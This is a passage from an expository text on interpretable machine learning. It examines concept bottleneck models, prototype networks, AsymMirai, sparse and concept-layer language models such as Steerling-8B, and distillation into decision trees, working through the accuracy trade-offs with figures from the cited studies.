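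The team tried all three on two tasks. One was grading arthritis from 36,369 knee X-rays on a scale from 0 to 3, using ten findings such as bone spurs and narrowed joint space. The other was telling apart 200 species in 11,788 bird photographs, using 112 attributes such as wing colour. The X-ray column gives the root mean square error, which is roughly the typical size of a mistake in the grade:

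| Model | X-rays: error in grade | Birds: wrong species |
|---|---|---|
| Independent bottleneck | 0.435 | 24.0% |
| Sequential bottleneck | 0.418 | 24.3% |
| Joint bottleneck | 0.418 | 19.9% |
| Ordinary network | 0.441 | 17.5% |
| Ordinary network that also learned the concepts | 0.425 | 16.2% |

The last row is the fairest comparison because its unrestricted network was trained on the same concept labels. The joint bottleneck matches that network on the X-rays and is 3.7 points worse on the birds.

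The X-ray result makes sense because radiologists use these same ten findings to assign the grade, so the concepts leave out little that matters. They also make learning easier. With about a quarter of the data, the sequential model graded X-rays as well as the ordinary network did with all of it. Koh and colleagues analysed a simplified case in which the concepts depend linearly on the inputs and the label depends linearly on the concepts. With plenty of data, the independent bottleneck's estimation error, as a fraction of the ordinary model's, is at most

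((k/d) × label noise + concept noise) / (label noise + concept noise),

where k is the number of concepts, d is the number of inputs and noise means variance. With 10 concepts, 1,000 inputs, label noise of 1 and concept noise of 0.1, the fraction is 0.11 / 1.1, or a tenth.

### Correcting a concept

A person can change a concept score and see what the model would then predict. If a radiologist notices that a supposed bone spur is a flaw in the image, she can correct its score and the second stage will recalculate the grade. Koh and colleagues simulated this by replacing the model's scores with the values recorded in the dataset. On the X-rays, replacing the scores for two of the ten concepts reduced the error from over 0.4 to about 0.3.

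No radiologist took part in this experiment. A radiologist who supplies the two most useful findings has already done some of the grading, so a fair comparison would be with a black box whose output she could average with her own grade. Koh and colleagues acknowledge that they would need studies with people to show that a radiologist and a bottleneck model do better together than either does alone.

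Corrections can also make predictions worse. In a joint X-ray model with λ at only 0.01, replacing the scores with the true values slightly increased the error, because the second stage had learned to use scores that no longer measured what their names suggested.

Correcting concepts also failed to improve the joint bird model, the most accurate of the three bottlenecks. The researchers suspected that the format of the scores was partly responsible. When they passed probabilities to the second stage instead, corrections worked better, but the error before any correction rose from 19.9% to 22.4%. That made this version about five percentage points less accurate than the ordinary network.

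### Information hidden in the scores

A concept score can carry more information than its name suggests. For example, the first stage might give "black wing" a score of 0.91 for one black-winged species and 0.97 for another. The second stage can use that difference to tell the species apart, even though a reader sees the same concept in both cases. Researchers call this leakage, which raises accuracy but makes the explanation wrong.

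With enough concepts, a model can match a black box's decisions even if the concept names are arbitrary. Suppose a network summarises each image in two numbers, p and q, and the designer attaches arbitrary names to the scores p + q and p − q. Half the sum of the scores is p, and half the difference is q, so the second stage can recover both numbers and make any decision the black box could have made.

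*Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (De Santis, Tong and colleagues, 2026) cites several studies in which random words worked as well in practice as concepts chosen by people or language models. This can happen once there are at least about half as many concepts as numbers in the network's summary of an image.

They also tested an existing system in which an object detector looks for each concept only in photographs of the species associated with it. A concept that can be detected in only one species is almost the same as the species label. With random words as concepts, the system came close to the black box's accuracy on birds while using only one or two concepts per prediction, so its explanations would be short and readable but meaningless.

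Leakage can be reduced by limiting how many concepts each decision uses. To count the concepts used, De Santis and colleagues multiply each concept's score by its weight, ignore minus signs, and find how many of the largest contributions it takes to reach 95% of the total. If the contributions are 4, 3, 2, 0.6 and 0.4, the first three make up 90% and the fourth brings the total to 96%, so the count is four. When the average count on the bird data was between three and five, their method did better with real concepts than with random words. At ten or more, that advantage had mostly disappeared. Even at low counts, random words gave much better accuracy than chance, so the limit reduces leakage but does not eliminate it.

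### Matching patches to training photographs

A prototype network needs no list of concepts. It compares parts of a new image with parts of training images and gives reasons of the form "this looks like that". Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *This Looks Like That*, introduced the best-known design, ProtoPNet, which classifies a bird as follows:

1. An image network divides the photograph into a 7-by-7 grid and describes each of the 49 patches with a few hundred numbers.
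2. The model compares every patch with every prototype, which is a stored description of a patch from a training photograph. There are ten prototypes for each species, so 2,000 for 200 species.
3. For each prototype, it finds the closest patch and turns the squared distance d² into a similarity score, log((d² + 1) / (d² + ε)), where ε is a tiny constant.
4. It multiplies the similarities by weights and adds them up for each species. The species with the highest total wins.

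If ε is 0.0001, for example, a perfect match scores 9.2, a squared distance of 0.1 scores 2.4, and a squared distance of 1 scores 0.7.

Training first adjusts the image network and the prototypes so that each photograph has a patch close to a prototype of its own species and none close to those of other species. The next step replaces each prototype with the nearest patch from a training photograph of the same species, so that people can look at the prototype. A final step refits the weights and pushes most of those linking a prototype to other species towards zero, so the model relies less on reasons such as "it doesn't look like a sparrow".

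In one photograph of a red-bellied woodpecker, the bird's head matched a prototype head with a similarity of 6.499, and its wing matched a prototype wing with a similarity of 4.392. If both weights are 1, their value at the start of training, these two matches add 10.891 points to the woodpecker's total. The model scores the other eight woodpecker prototypes and those of every other species the same way. It identified this bird correctly.

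Chen and colleagues built ProtoPNets on six standard image networks and compared each with the original network on cropped photographs:

| Image network | With prototypes | Without prototypes |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 76.1% | 74.6% |
| VGG-19 | 78.0% | 75.1% |
| ResNet-34 | 79.2% | 82.3% |
| ResNet-152 | 78.0% | 81.5% |
| DenseNet-121 | 80.2% | 80.5% |
| DenseNet-161 | 80.1% | 82.2% |

Adding prototypes made the two weakest networks more accurate and the other four less accurate. The best network without prototypes beat the best one with them by 2.1 points. Adding the scores of three ProtoPNets raised accuracy on cropped images to 84.8%, close to the 85.1% of a leading black box. But the combined model has about 6,000 prototypes, and combining three ordinary networks would probably raise their accuracy too. On uncropped photographs, a combination of three ProtoPNets reached 80.8%, compared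 with 86.5% for the best network in the comparison.

### Matches that people do not see

The explanation "this head looks like that head" is useful only if the model's measure of similarity agrees with the reader's judgment. Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021), in *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, showed that the two may differ. In one experiment, they started with an image of a bird that ProtoPNet had classified correctly, partly because the bird's head matched a prototype head. They then changed some pixels too slightly for a person to notice. The model still named the right species, but it now matched the prototype head to the bird's stomach, in one example with an even higher similarity score than before.

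Someone has to design such changes deliberately, and neural networks of every kind are vulnerable to them. A second experiment showed a more worrying problem, because it could arise by accident. Hoffmann and colleagues applied heavy JPEG compression to the training photographs of half the species, as might happen if the images came from different sources. ProtoPNet then found strong matches in compressed test photographs of those species. On the uncompressed versions, which look almost the same to a person, the similarities dropped sharply and accuracy fell. The model had learned to use traces of compression, even though its explanations pointed to heads and wings.

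A birdwatcher would notice if a model matched a bird's head to a stomach, but a doctor might miss an equally absurd match in a scan. Hoffmann and colleagues found that training on altered images made the matches more reliable but reduced the model's accuracy.

Elhadri, Michalski and colleagues (2025), in *This looks like what?*, reviewed 53 papers on prototype models and found several attempts to fix these and other problems:

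- ProtoPool shares prototypes between classes, which reduces the number of near-duplicates.
- ProtoTree arranges prototypes in a decision tree, so a reader can follow one path of yes-or-no matches.
- PIP-Net uses fewer prototypes, aims to make them fit human ideas of similarity, and can decline to answer when nothing matches well.
- LucidPPN separates out colour, so a reader can tell how much it contributed, though not whether shape or texture explains the rest.
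- Other methods show several example patches for each prototype or let people delete prototypes that show only background.

*This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition* (2020) adds a second method to explain ProtoPNet's prototypes. This may help readers, but it brings back the post-hoc explanation that ProtoPNet was meant to make unnecessary. Elhadri and colleagues conclude that prototype models are not yet a competitive alternative to explaining a black box afterwards, and list accuracy among the things that still need to improve.

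### Comparing the left and right breast

Mirai is a black box that predicts a woman's risk of breast cancer over the next five years from four mammogram images, two of each breast. An image network processes each picture, and a transformer, a second large network, combines the results. To find out what Mirai relied on, *AsymMirai* (Donnelly, Moffett and colleagues, 2024) replaced the images of one breast with mirror images of the other, so that the two sides were identical. Mirai then consistently predicted a low risk, even when the images contained lesions that needed attention. It seemed to depend heavily on differences between the breasts.

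AsymMirai keeps Mirai's image network but replaces the transformer with a simple calculation. For each of the two pairs of images, it compares the network's features at matching places in the left and right breasts and finds the small window where they differ most. The risk score is the average of the two differences. A radiologist can see the windows on the mammogram.

Donnelly and colleagues tested both models on screening mammograms from Emory University, with these AUCs:

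| Years ahead | Patients | AsymMirai | Mirai |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16,314 | 0.79 | 0.84 |
| 2 | 10,523 | 0.69 | 0.74 |
| 3 | 8,408 | 0.68 | 0.72 |
| 4 | 6,807 | 0.67 | 0.72 |
| 5 | 5,419 | 0.66 | 0.71 |

The gap of 0.05 between AsymMirai and Mirai is not trivial when guessing already gives 0.5, although the paper describes the two as performing similarly. At five years, AsymMirai keeps about three quarters of Mirai's advantage over guessing. The confidence intervals overlap, but both models scored the same patients, and the difference was significant for every period in a test that accounts for this.

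The gap also varied between groups of patients. At five years, it was 0.01 for women under 50, 0.04 for white women and 0.07 for African American women, although these figures are less certain because the groups are smaller. A hospital that chose the simpler model might therefore lose more accuracy for some patients than for others.

The source of the images matters at least as much as the choice between these models. Removing diagnostic mammograms, which doctors order to investigate a suspected problem, lowered Mirai's five-year AUC from 0.76 to 0.71. *Artificial Intelligence-Driven Personalization in Breast Cancer Screening* reports that Mirai had a C-index of 0.76 to 0.81 in test sets from the United States, Sweden and Taiwan, but *Validation of the Mirai model for predicting breast cancer risk*, a study of Mexican women, reports 0.63.

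Seeing the window can help a radiologist catch mistakes. AsymMirai gave one healthy woman a moderate risk because an implant was missing from one of her images, and another a high risk because a breast was badly positioned. In both cases a radiologist could check the heat map and window. Mirai was right about the first woman and wrong about the second, but a radiologist couldn't tell from its score alone which prediction to trust.

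Donnelly and colleagues also report an AUC of 0.92 at three years for 183 patients whose window stayed in nearly the same place from one screening to the next. This evidence is much weaker because they found the subgroup by analysing the results afterwards. In the matching five-year group, only five patients developed cancer.

### The gap on larger image collections

Koh and colleagues needed people to mark every concept, which is impractical for ImageNet, a standard collection of 1.3 million training photographs in 1,000 categories. Later researchers asked language models to suggest concepts and used vision-language models, which link pictures to text, to find them in the photographs. Some suggestions were useless, such as "warm to the touch" and "medical report" for photographs of skin lesions.

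De Santis and colleagues, whose work MIT announced in March 2026 in *Improving AI models’ ability to explain their predictions*, take the concepts from a trained black box instead:

1. Split the black box's internal activity into features with a sparse autoencoder, the tool that Bricken and colleagues used on a language model.
2. Show GPT-4.1, a language model that accepts images, ten pictures that activate a feature and ten that don't, and ask it to name the feature.
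3. Have GPT-4.1 mark whether that concept is present in about 1,000 selected images.
4. Train a new layer to predict these marks from the black box's features.
5. Fit a linear model from the concepts to the label, with most weights at zero.

Naming and marking a concept costs about 16 cents, so the 2,648 concepts for ImageNet cost around $420. *Concepts from Representations* (2026) also uses a sparse autoencoder, but applies it to CLIP, a general vision-language model, and uses language models to filter out concepts that are hard to see or describe only the background.

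These are the accuracies when about five concepts account for 95% of each decision:

| Images | Black box | De Santis and colleagues | Best earlier concept model they ran |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 76.7% | 73.7% | 69.1% |
| Skin lesions | 79.4% | 72.8% | 64.6% |
| ImageNet | 76.2% | 72.2% | 62.2% |

On ImageNet, the concept model makes about 2,000 more mistakes than the black box on 50,000 test photographs. Allowing more concepts per decision narrows the average accuracy gap to 2.5 points, but leakage probably explains some of that gain. The concept model loses the most accuracy on skin lesions, the only medical task of the three.

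The table compares each concept model only with the network it was built on, which understates the full loss of accuracy. The ImageNet network is a ResNet-50, an old design that is clearly less accurate than newer networks. On the birds, the black box is almost ten points below the 86.5% that Chen and colleagues listed for the best network years earlier. The same kind of concept layer might also lose three or four points on a stronger network, but De Santis and colleagues haven't shown this.

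### Whether a readable last layer is enough

All of these models begin with a deep network whose computation nobody can follow. De Santis and colleagues say that their final layer is interpretable but that the prediction of concepts "remains a black-box". None of these models is fully interpretable if that means a person can follow how the model reaches each output.

Concept-based classifiers can still be more useful than a black box if people can check the concepts directly. A radiologist can look for a bone spur without knowing how the network detected it, much as a reader can judge the score of a phrase in Aug-GAM without understanding BERT. In one example from De Santis and colleagues, the model misdiagnosed a skin lesion because it wrongly detected "clustered blue-gray ovoid nests", a mistake a dermatologist could have caught by looking at the picture. Setting that concept to zero produced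 the correct diagnosis.

Prototypes are harder to check. A person can see which two patches the model matched, but not whether it matched them by shape, colour or image compression. AsymMirai is somewhere in between. A radiologist can see where the network found the largest difference between the two breasts, and may recognise an implant there, but can't see what the network measured.

Checking concepts one image at a time doesn't reveal what the first stage depends on. Koh and colleagues pasted each bird species onto its own type of background for training, then shuffled the backgrounds for testing, so a cuckoo might move from a forest path to a coffee shop. The ordinary network misidentified the species in 62.7% of test images, and the joint bottleneck in 48.2%. The bottleneck depended less on the background, but its concept error rate was 6.9%, compared with 3.1% on the original photographs.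 Its scores for wings and beaks probably still depended partly on the background, and inspecting the last layer wouldn't have shown this.

Leakage is easier to prevent than this kind of dependence. In an independent bottleneck, the second stage learns only from true concept labels, so it can't learn a code hidden in the first stage's scores. On the birds, the independent bottleneck was 7.8 percentage points less accurate than an ordinary network that also learned the concepts. On the knee X-rays, its error in the grade was only 0.01 higher, which is within the variation between training runs.

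## Language models designed to be interpretable

The text classifiers described so far choose among a few labels, such as "positive" and "negative" for a film review. A language model that writes text has to choose each new token, a word or part of a word, from a vocabulary of perhaps 100,000, and nobody has a short list of rules that does this well. Some researchers therefore keep a large neural network but change its design before training to make it easier to interpret. They try to make either the network's internal parts or only its last step interpretable.

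### Turning a higher loss into extra compute

Developers usually judge a language model by its loss, the average of −log(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the correct token. It's hard to know how much a 5% higher loss matters until we convert it into compute, the number of calculations used in training.

Loss falls slowly and fairly predictably as compute grows, roughly as

loss = a × compute^(−0.05),

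where a is a constant. Doubling the compute reduces the loss by only 3.4%. If an interpretable model's loss is r times that of an ordinary model with the same compute, it needs r^(1/0.05), or r^20, times as much compute to catch up:

| Loss of the interpretable model | Compute needed to catch up |
|---|---|
| 1% higher | 1.2 times |
| 5% higher | 2.7 times |
| 10% higher | 6.7 times |
| 25% higher | 87 times |

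The exponent varies between kinds of model. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) estimated it at −0.060 for ordinary models, which predict the next token, and −0.053 for models that fill in missing tokens. At −0.060, a 5% higher loss corresponds to 2.3 times the compute instead of 2.7. The formula also assumes that loss can reach zero, but no model could predict every word of a text. The same gap takes more compute to close as models approach the lowest possible loss.

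### Encouraging one concept per neuron

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, tried to discourage polysemantic neurons, which respond to several unrelated things, by changing the function that a network applies to the neurons in certain layers. Their function, SoLU, is

SoLU(xᵢ) = xᵢ × exp(xᵢ) / (exp(x₁) + … + exp(xₙ)).

If one neuron has an activity of 4 and three others have 0, SoLU leaves them almost unchanged. If all four have an activity of 1, it reduces each to 0.25. SoLU therefore largely preserves the signal for a concept that has its own neuron and weakens the signal for one spread over many neurons.

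On its own, SoLU made models perform like ordinary models 30–50% smaller, and larger models lost more. With the same training text, compute is roughly proportional to size, so an ordinary model could have done as well with 50–70% of the compute. Anthropic's team recovered this loss by adding LayerNorm, a step that rescales a layer's activity to a standard size. The new models, which had up to 50 billion parameters, performed like ordinary models 0.95 to 1.05 times their size.

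LayerNorm also scales the faint patterns back up, so the network can still use concepts spread over many neurons. Elhage and colleagues found signs of this in a neuron that seemed to respond to "left" and "right", mostly when the words described parts of the body. After the rescaling, its weaker activity was much more likely to come from unrelated text. This was an informal check by one researcher, but it fits the recovery in performance. LayerNorm may have restored accuracy partly by letting the network keep some concepts in a form that is hard to interpret, which SoLU was meant to prevent.

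To measure readability, members of the team spent a minute or two examining each neuron without knowing which model it came from. They called a neuron interpretable if a single rule explained at least 80% of its strongest responses. In models of up to 40 layers, the share of interpretable neurons rose from about 35% to 60%. In the largest model it rose only from 33% to 42%, a difference of about five neurons out of 60, which could easily be chance. The researchers later became more pessimistic about this test because it ignores weak responses, where the hidden concepts would be.

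### Removing almost all of the connections

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, went further and removed most of the connections between neurons. After every training update, their program keeps the largest weights in each part of the network and sets the others to zero. It zeroes more weights as training goes on, until only about one in 1,000 is left in the sparsest models. Each neuron then has few enough connections for a person to trace.

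The OpenAI team trained these networks on Python code and gave them 20 small tasks, each a choice between two tokens. For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit, or set of connected parts, that could do it alone. They froze every other part at its average activity and required the circuit to reach a loss of 0.15, which means giving the right token a probability of about 86%. Guessing would give a loss of 0.69.

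In one task, the network has to close a piece of quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit works as follows:

1. Near the start of the network, one neuron detects an opening quotation mark of either kind. A second neuron is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
2. Later, an attention head, a component that copies information between tokens, uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark.
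3. The head copies the second neuron's signal from there to the end of the text.
4. A positive signal makes the network choose a double mark, and a negative one makes it choose a single mark.

The whole circuit has 12 parts and 9 connections. The team also ran the reverse test, removing each task's circuit and leaving the rest of the network intact, and the network did much worse.

A second circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. It gives each opening bracket a signal and averages that signal over all the tokens so far. Suppose the signal is 1 for an opening bracket and 0 for everything else. Two opening brackets among 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, but two among 40 give 0.05, which is less than the 0.1 from a single bracket among 10. The researchers therefore expected the network to mistake a long nested list for a simple one, and it did. This correct prediction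 is strong evidence for their explanation, because they hadn't used the failure to find the circuit. Ordinary networks of similar ability made the same mistake.

At the same loss on Python code, sparse networks had circuits about 16 times smaller than dense ones. Removing more weights from a network of fixed size made its circuits smaller still but raised its loss. In the range the team tested, enlarging the network while keeping the number of non-zero weights fixed reduced both loss and circuit size. But keeping a network interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights remains difficult. GPT-3, the 2020 model whose abilities the team hopes to match, has 175 billion weights.

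Gao and colleagues estimate that a sparse network needs 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as an ordinary one of comparable ability, both in training and in use. By the formula above, this is equivalent to a 26–41% higher loss. Part of the inefficiency comes from hardware designed to multiply full blocks of numbers. On Nvidia's H100 chip, the circuits for block multiplication are about 16 times as fast as the general-purpose ones, but a sparse network's scattered weights make poor use of them. Better software and training methods could reduce the inefficiency, but the team thinks even specialised chips could not remove it. They consider it infeasible to train frontier models this way.

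Even in these small networks, people have interpreted only a few circuits. The researchers spent about a day on each of three tasks, which they chose because the circuits looked simple. Explaining how a circuit's components perform one task also leaves much of what they do unexplained. The four main components of the quotation circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the task uses nine of them. The main components of the bracket circuit have 283 connections, and parts that the researchers left out of their explanation have more than 1,200 others.

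A follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), examined single weights instead of whole circuits. It found that a substantial fraction of the non-zero weights could be interpreted individually, far more than in ordinary networks. A sparse network might therefore be decomposable but not simulatable, like a network with a label on every neuron. The same weight can also do different things in different circuits.

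### Adding up the senses of words

A much cheaper approach leaves most of the network alone and makes only its last step readable. In *Backpack Language Models* (2023), John Hewitt and colleagues gave each word several "sense vectors", lists of numbers that describe different ways the word can affect what comes next. *Character-level Chinese Backpack Language Models* (2023) sets out the calculation, which amounts to

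score of next word y = sum over earlier words j and senses ℓ of weight(j, ℓ) × match(sense ℓ of word j, y).

The weights are never negative and depend on the whole text so far, while the match depends only on the two words and the sense. If one sense of "bank" has a match of 3 with "loan" and a weight of 0.8, it adds 2.4 to the score of "loan". If another sense has a match of 2 with "river" and a weight of 0.1, it adds only 0.2 to the score of "river".

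A reader can see what a sense does by listing the words that match it most strongly, and the list is the same in every sentence. Hewitt and colleagues did not assign roles to the senses, but they found that one sense of almost every word favoured related words in general. Another favoured words that tend to come immediately afterwards, and a third, for verbs, favoured the verb's usual objects.

A Backpack with 170 million parameters matched the loss of GPT-2 small, an ordinary model with 124 million, so at that size it needed about 37% more parameters to predict with sums a reader can inspect. But an ordinary transformer sets the weights in those sums, and a reader can't follow why it gave one sense of a word a weight of 0.8 and another 0.1. The same problem arises with the tabular foundation model that predicts from a weighted average of past patients.

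### Named concepts in a language model

In *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models* (2024), Sun and colleagues adapted the concept bottleneck from images to text and used it both to classify texts and to generate them. Their method doesn't need people or GPT-4 to label the concepts, so they could train classifiers on datasets of over 500,000 texts.

Interpretable models are harder to design for generating text than for classifying it, because no fixed list of concepts covers everything a sentence might express. Designers can add unnamed concepts that the network learns during training, but the network can then do much of its computation with these unlabelled concepts.

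Steerling-8B, from the company Guide Labs, applies this idea to a model with eight billion parameters. An automated system labelled more than a trillion tokens of training text with over 33,000 concepts, such as "state elections" and "Mediterranean cuisine". The model is a diffusion language model, which learns to fill in missing tokens and can work on several at once. Before it chooses a token, it divides the network's internal state into three parts:

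internal state = named concepts + unnamed concepts + remainder.

The last step is linear, so each token's score is exactly the sum of the contributions from each concept and the remainder. Users can also strengthen or suppress a concept without retraining the model.

### What the company claims

In February 2026, Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* announced the first interpretable model that could trace any token it generated to the user's input, understandable concepts and its training data. Guide Labs' *Steering Interpretable Language Models* said the concept layer "forces every prediction through human-interpretable concepts".

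The technical report by Madsen and colleagues, who built the model, supports weaker versions of these claims. The remainder is what is left after subtracting the two kinds of concept from the internal state, so the three parts always add up to the original and the layer doesn't block any information. Randomly dropping the remainder during training discourages the model from relying on it, but the finished model can still use it. The word "trace" also overstates the link to training data, because the system searches for passages that resemble the output, which doesn't show that those passages caused it.

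Madsen and colleagues measured how much of each token's score comes from concepts and reported an average of 87.6%. That figure includes the unnamed concepts, which far outnumber the named ones. It would be the same if named concepts contributed 10% and unnamed ones 77.6%. The measure also ignores whether contributions are positive or negative. If the named concepts add 10 to a token's score, the unnamed ones subtract 10 and the remainder adds 2, the concepts account for 20/22, or 91%, even though they cancel out and leave only the remainder's 2 as the final score. Such extreme cancellation may be rare, but we can't determine how rare from the average.

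In a forum post titled *Steerling-8B*, one reader worried that training a network to match concept labels could make it look interpretable even if those concepts had no effect on its decisions. The design partly addresses this concern, because the concepts do affect the scores of tokens. But a concept's name could still be misleading, because the labels show only that the concept appears somewhere in a passage, and its score may carry other information, as happens with image classifiers. When a language model rated how well the tokens each concept promotes matched the concept's name, Steerling averaged 3.77 out of 5.

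All of these measurements come from Guide Labs. An outside researcher could learn more by switching off the unnamed concepts and the remainder, then measuring how much the loss rises. Another useful test would be to replace the concept names with random words before training, as De Santis and colleagues did for photographs.

Even if both tests went well, most of the model would still be unreadable. The concept layer has about 4% of the parameters. The other 96% determine which concepts are active, and nobody can follow how. Guide Labs itself calls Steerling "not a fully transparent model".

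### Whether the cost grows with size

Madsen and colleagues also trained smaller models with and without the concept layer, over a thousandfold range of compute. A shorter web version of their report, Guide Labs' *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026), says that the two kinds improve at the same rate, with a small constant gap between them. The exponents in the full report differ:

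| Type of model | Ordinary | With concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Predicts the next token | −0.060 | −0.070 |
| Diffusion | −0.053 | −0.072 |

These exponents imply that over a thousandfold increase in compute, the concept models' loss falls by an extra 7% for next-token models and 12% for diffusion models, which suggests that the penalty shrinks as models get larger.

The likely reason is that the list of concepts stays the same length as models grow, so the concept layer takes up about 89% of a model with 10 million parameters but only 4% of Steerling. This puts the smallest concept models at a large disadvantage, which shrinks with size. Madsen and colleagues warn that this probably makes the slopes for concept models too steep. If we extended the lines, concept models would eventually beat ordinary ones, but nothing in their design gives a reason to expect that.

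If the penalty instead settles at a 5% higher loss, the formula above implies that catching up takes 2.7 times as much compute at any model size. That would add $17,000 to a $10,000 training run and $170 million to a $100 million one, so a fixed percentage penalty can be a serious obstacle for the largest developers.

The full-size model provides limited evidence about the penalty. From the smaller concept models, Madsen and colleagues predicted that Steerling would have a loss of 2.61, and the actual figure was 2.72. They present this as a successful forecast, and it was much closer than the 2.25 predicted by a straight-line extrapolation, but a 4% difference in loss still corresponds to roughly a twofold difference in compute. The forecast concerns how concept models improve with size, so measuring the penalty at eight billion parameters would require an ordinary diffusion model of that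 size trained on the same text.

The comparison also leaves out any accuracy lost by choosing diffusion over next-token prediction, because the researchers compare each concept model with an ordinary model of the same type. This omission matters because Guide Labs preferred diffusion partly for interpretability. A model trained with missing tokens has learned to handle missing words, which helps when estimating how much a word in the prompt mattered.

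### Steerling and ordinary models

Guide Labs compared Steerling with six ordinary models of similar size on seven benchmarks. Two of these test mathematics, so the last column gives the average of the other five:

| Model | Training compute | Average of all seven | Average without mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 1 | 51.6 | 61.8 |
| LLaMA2 7B | about 2 times | 48.2 | 64.0 |
| DeepSeek 7B | about 2 times | 49.3 | 64.3 |
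| LLaDA 8B | about 2 times | 61.8 | 66.1 |
| OLMo 2 7B | about 4 times | 67.3 | 76.9 |
| Gemma 1 7B | about 5 times | 60.4 | 70.4 |
| LLaMA3 8B | about 16 times | 60.0 | 71.1 |

The company says that Steerling is within about 10% of the others on average and ahead of those with comparable compute. The first claim is roughly right, since the six average 57.8. The second depends on GSM8K, a set of school-level math word problems, on which Steerling scores 44.4, compared with 13.1 for LLaMA2 and 17.4 for DeepSeek. Steerling trails both on the average of the five other tests. Its final stage of training used extra mathematics and code, which probably explains its lead on GSM8K better than the concept layer does. LLaDA, another diffusion model, used about as much compute as LLaMA2 and DeepSeek and scores ten points higher than Steerling overall.

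These results don't isolate the effect of interpretability on accuracy, because the models differ in their training text as well as their design. Steerling also used the least compute, so it should be somewhat behind even if the concept layer did not reduce its accuracy. The table shows that a model with a partly readable last step can be about as useful as ordinary models of its size from 2023.

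Steerling is much less accurate than frontier models. It scores 46.4% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic and professional knowledge on which guessing gives 25%. OpenAI reported 86.4% for GPT-4 in March 2023, and frontier models have improved a great deal since. Most of that gap probably comes from size and compute, since LLaMA3 8B scores only 65.4%. But if sparse networks need at least 100 times the compute and nobody has measured the penalty for concept layers beyond small models, developers have little basis for predicting how either design would affect the accuracy or compute needs of a frontier model.

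## Training a readable model to imitate a black box

In distillation, a developer trains a black box, then trains a small readable model (the student) to reproduce its outputs. If the student predicts well enough, a hospital can use it instead of the black box, so doctors don't have to rely on an explanation of a model they can't follow. Other developers keep the black box and use the student only to explain it, and some use distillation to copy control policies.

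It isn't obvious why imitating a black box should make a readable model more accurate. Everything the black box learned came from the training data, and the developer could fit the readable model to the same data directly.

### Why a teacher can help

Suppose five patients fall into the same leaf of a decision tree, and each has a 40% risk of dying. The leaf should predict survival. But the training data record only who died, and there is a 32% chance that at least three of the five did, in which case the leaf predicts death. A good black box has learned from thousands of other patients, so its estimates leave out much of the luck in individual outcomes. It might give these five patients risks between 35% and 45%, and a leaf fitted to those estimates would predict survival.

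Probabilities also carry more information than labels. A picture of a digit might be labeled just "7", but if the teacher outputs 90% for "7" and 9% for "1", the student can also learn that the picture somewhat resembles a 1.

The black box can also label new inputs. A tree of depth eight has up to 256 leaves, so 7,000 court records provide about 27 per leaf. If a developer generates a million artificial records and labels them with the black box, each leaf gets about 3,900.

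These benefits reduce the student's estimation error but not its approximation error. With squared error this follows from a short formula. If s is the student's predicted risk, p is the true risk and y is 1 or 0 for what happened, then

average of (s − y)² = average of (s − p)² + average of p(1 − p).

The last term is the same for every student, so the student that best fits a perfect teacher, whose outputs equal p, also best fits an unlimited supply of real outcomes. A perfect teacher can therefore help the student no more than extra data would. A real teacher's outputs differ from p, and the student copies some of its mistakes.

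### Asking the network for more cases

In 1996, Craven and Shavlik, in *Extracting Tree-structured Representations of Trained Networks*, introduced a program called TREPAN, which builds a decision tree from a neural network as follows:

1. Replace every training label with the network's prediction.
2. Find the leaf where a further split could do most to improve agreement with the network. This is the leaf with the highest value of (share of cases that reach it) × (share of those on which tree and network disagree).
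3. If fewer than 1,000 cases reach that leaf, invent more that satisfy every condition on the way to it, and label them with the network.
4. Choose the split that best separates the network's answers. A split can take the form "at least two of these three conditions hold".
5. Stop when the network gives nearly all the cases in each leaf the same answer, or when the tree has 15 splits.

Craven and Shavlik compared TREPAN with ID2-of-3, which uses the same kind of split but learns from the true labels. These are the percentages of correct answers on test cases:

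| Data | Number of cases | Network | TREPAN | ID2-of-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 303 | 84.5 | 81.8 | 74.6 |
| Votes in Congress | 435 | 92.2 | 90.8 | 87.8 |
| Promoters (a type of DNA sequence) | 468 | 90.6 | 87.6 | 83.5 |
| Protein-coding DNA | 20,000 | 94.1 | 91.4 | 90.9 |

TREPAN was always less accurate than the network and more accurate than ID2-of-3. Its lead over ID2-of-3 was 7.2 points with 303 heart patients but only 0.5 points with 20,000 stretches of DNA, as we would expect if imitating a network helps mainly when data is scarce. On the DNA dataset, imitation mainly made the tree smaller, with an average of 10 splits instead of 66.

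TREPAN's gains may be exaggerated, because ID2-of-3 and C4.5, a standard program of the period, both grow their trees one split at a time. C4.5 classified only 71.0% of the heart patients correctly, slightly less than Holte's one-column rule had achieved on heart disease records. A better search for a tree using the true labels might have achieved some of TREPAN's improvement without a network.

### What fidelity says about accuracy

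Fidelity is the share of inputs on which the student gives the same output as the teacher. It limits how far their accuracies can differ. Take 1,000 cases with two possible answers, a teacher that is right on 900 of them, and a student that agrees with the teacher on 950. On each of the other 50, exactly one of the two is right. If it is always the teacher, the student gets 850 right, and if it is always the student, it gets 950 right. The student's accuracy is therefore between 85% and 95%. In general,

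teacher's accuracy − (1 − fidelity) ≤ student's accuracy ≤ teacher's accuracy + (1 − fidelity).

TREPAN's fidelity on the heart patients was 94.1%, so its accuracy had to be between 78.6% and 90.4%. It was 81.8%, which means that the network was right and the tree wrong in 4.3% of all cases, and the tree was right and the network wrong in 1.6%. The teacher is usually right more often when the two disagree, so the student's accuracy tends to fall in the lower half of the possible range.

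A student with 95% fidelity can be up to five points less accurate than the black box, which is more than most of the gaps this dispute is about. To guarantee a loss of no more than one point, the student needs 99% fidelity. The guarantee also holds only for the cases used to measure fidelity, and invented records may be easier or harder than real patients' records.

### From compression to soft decision trees

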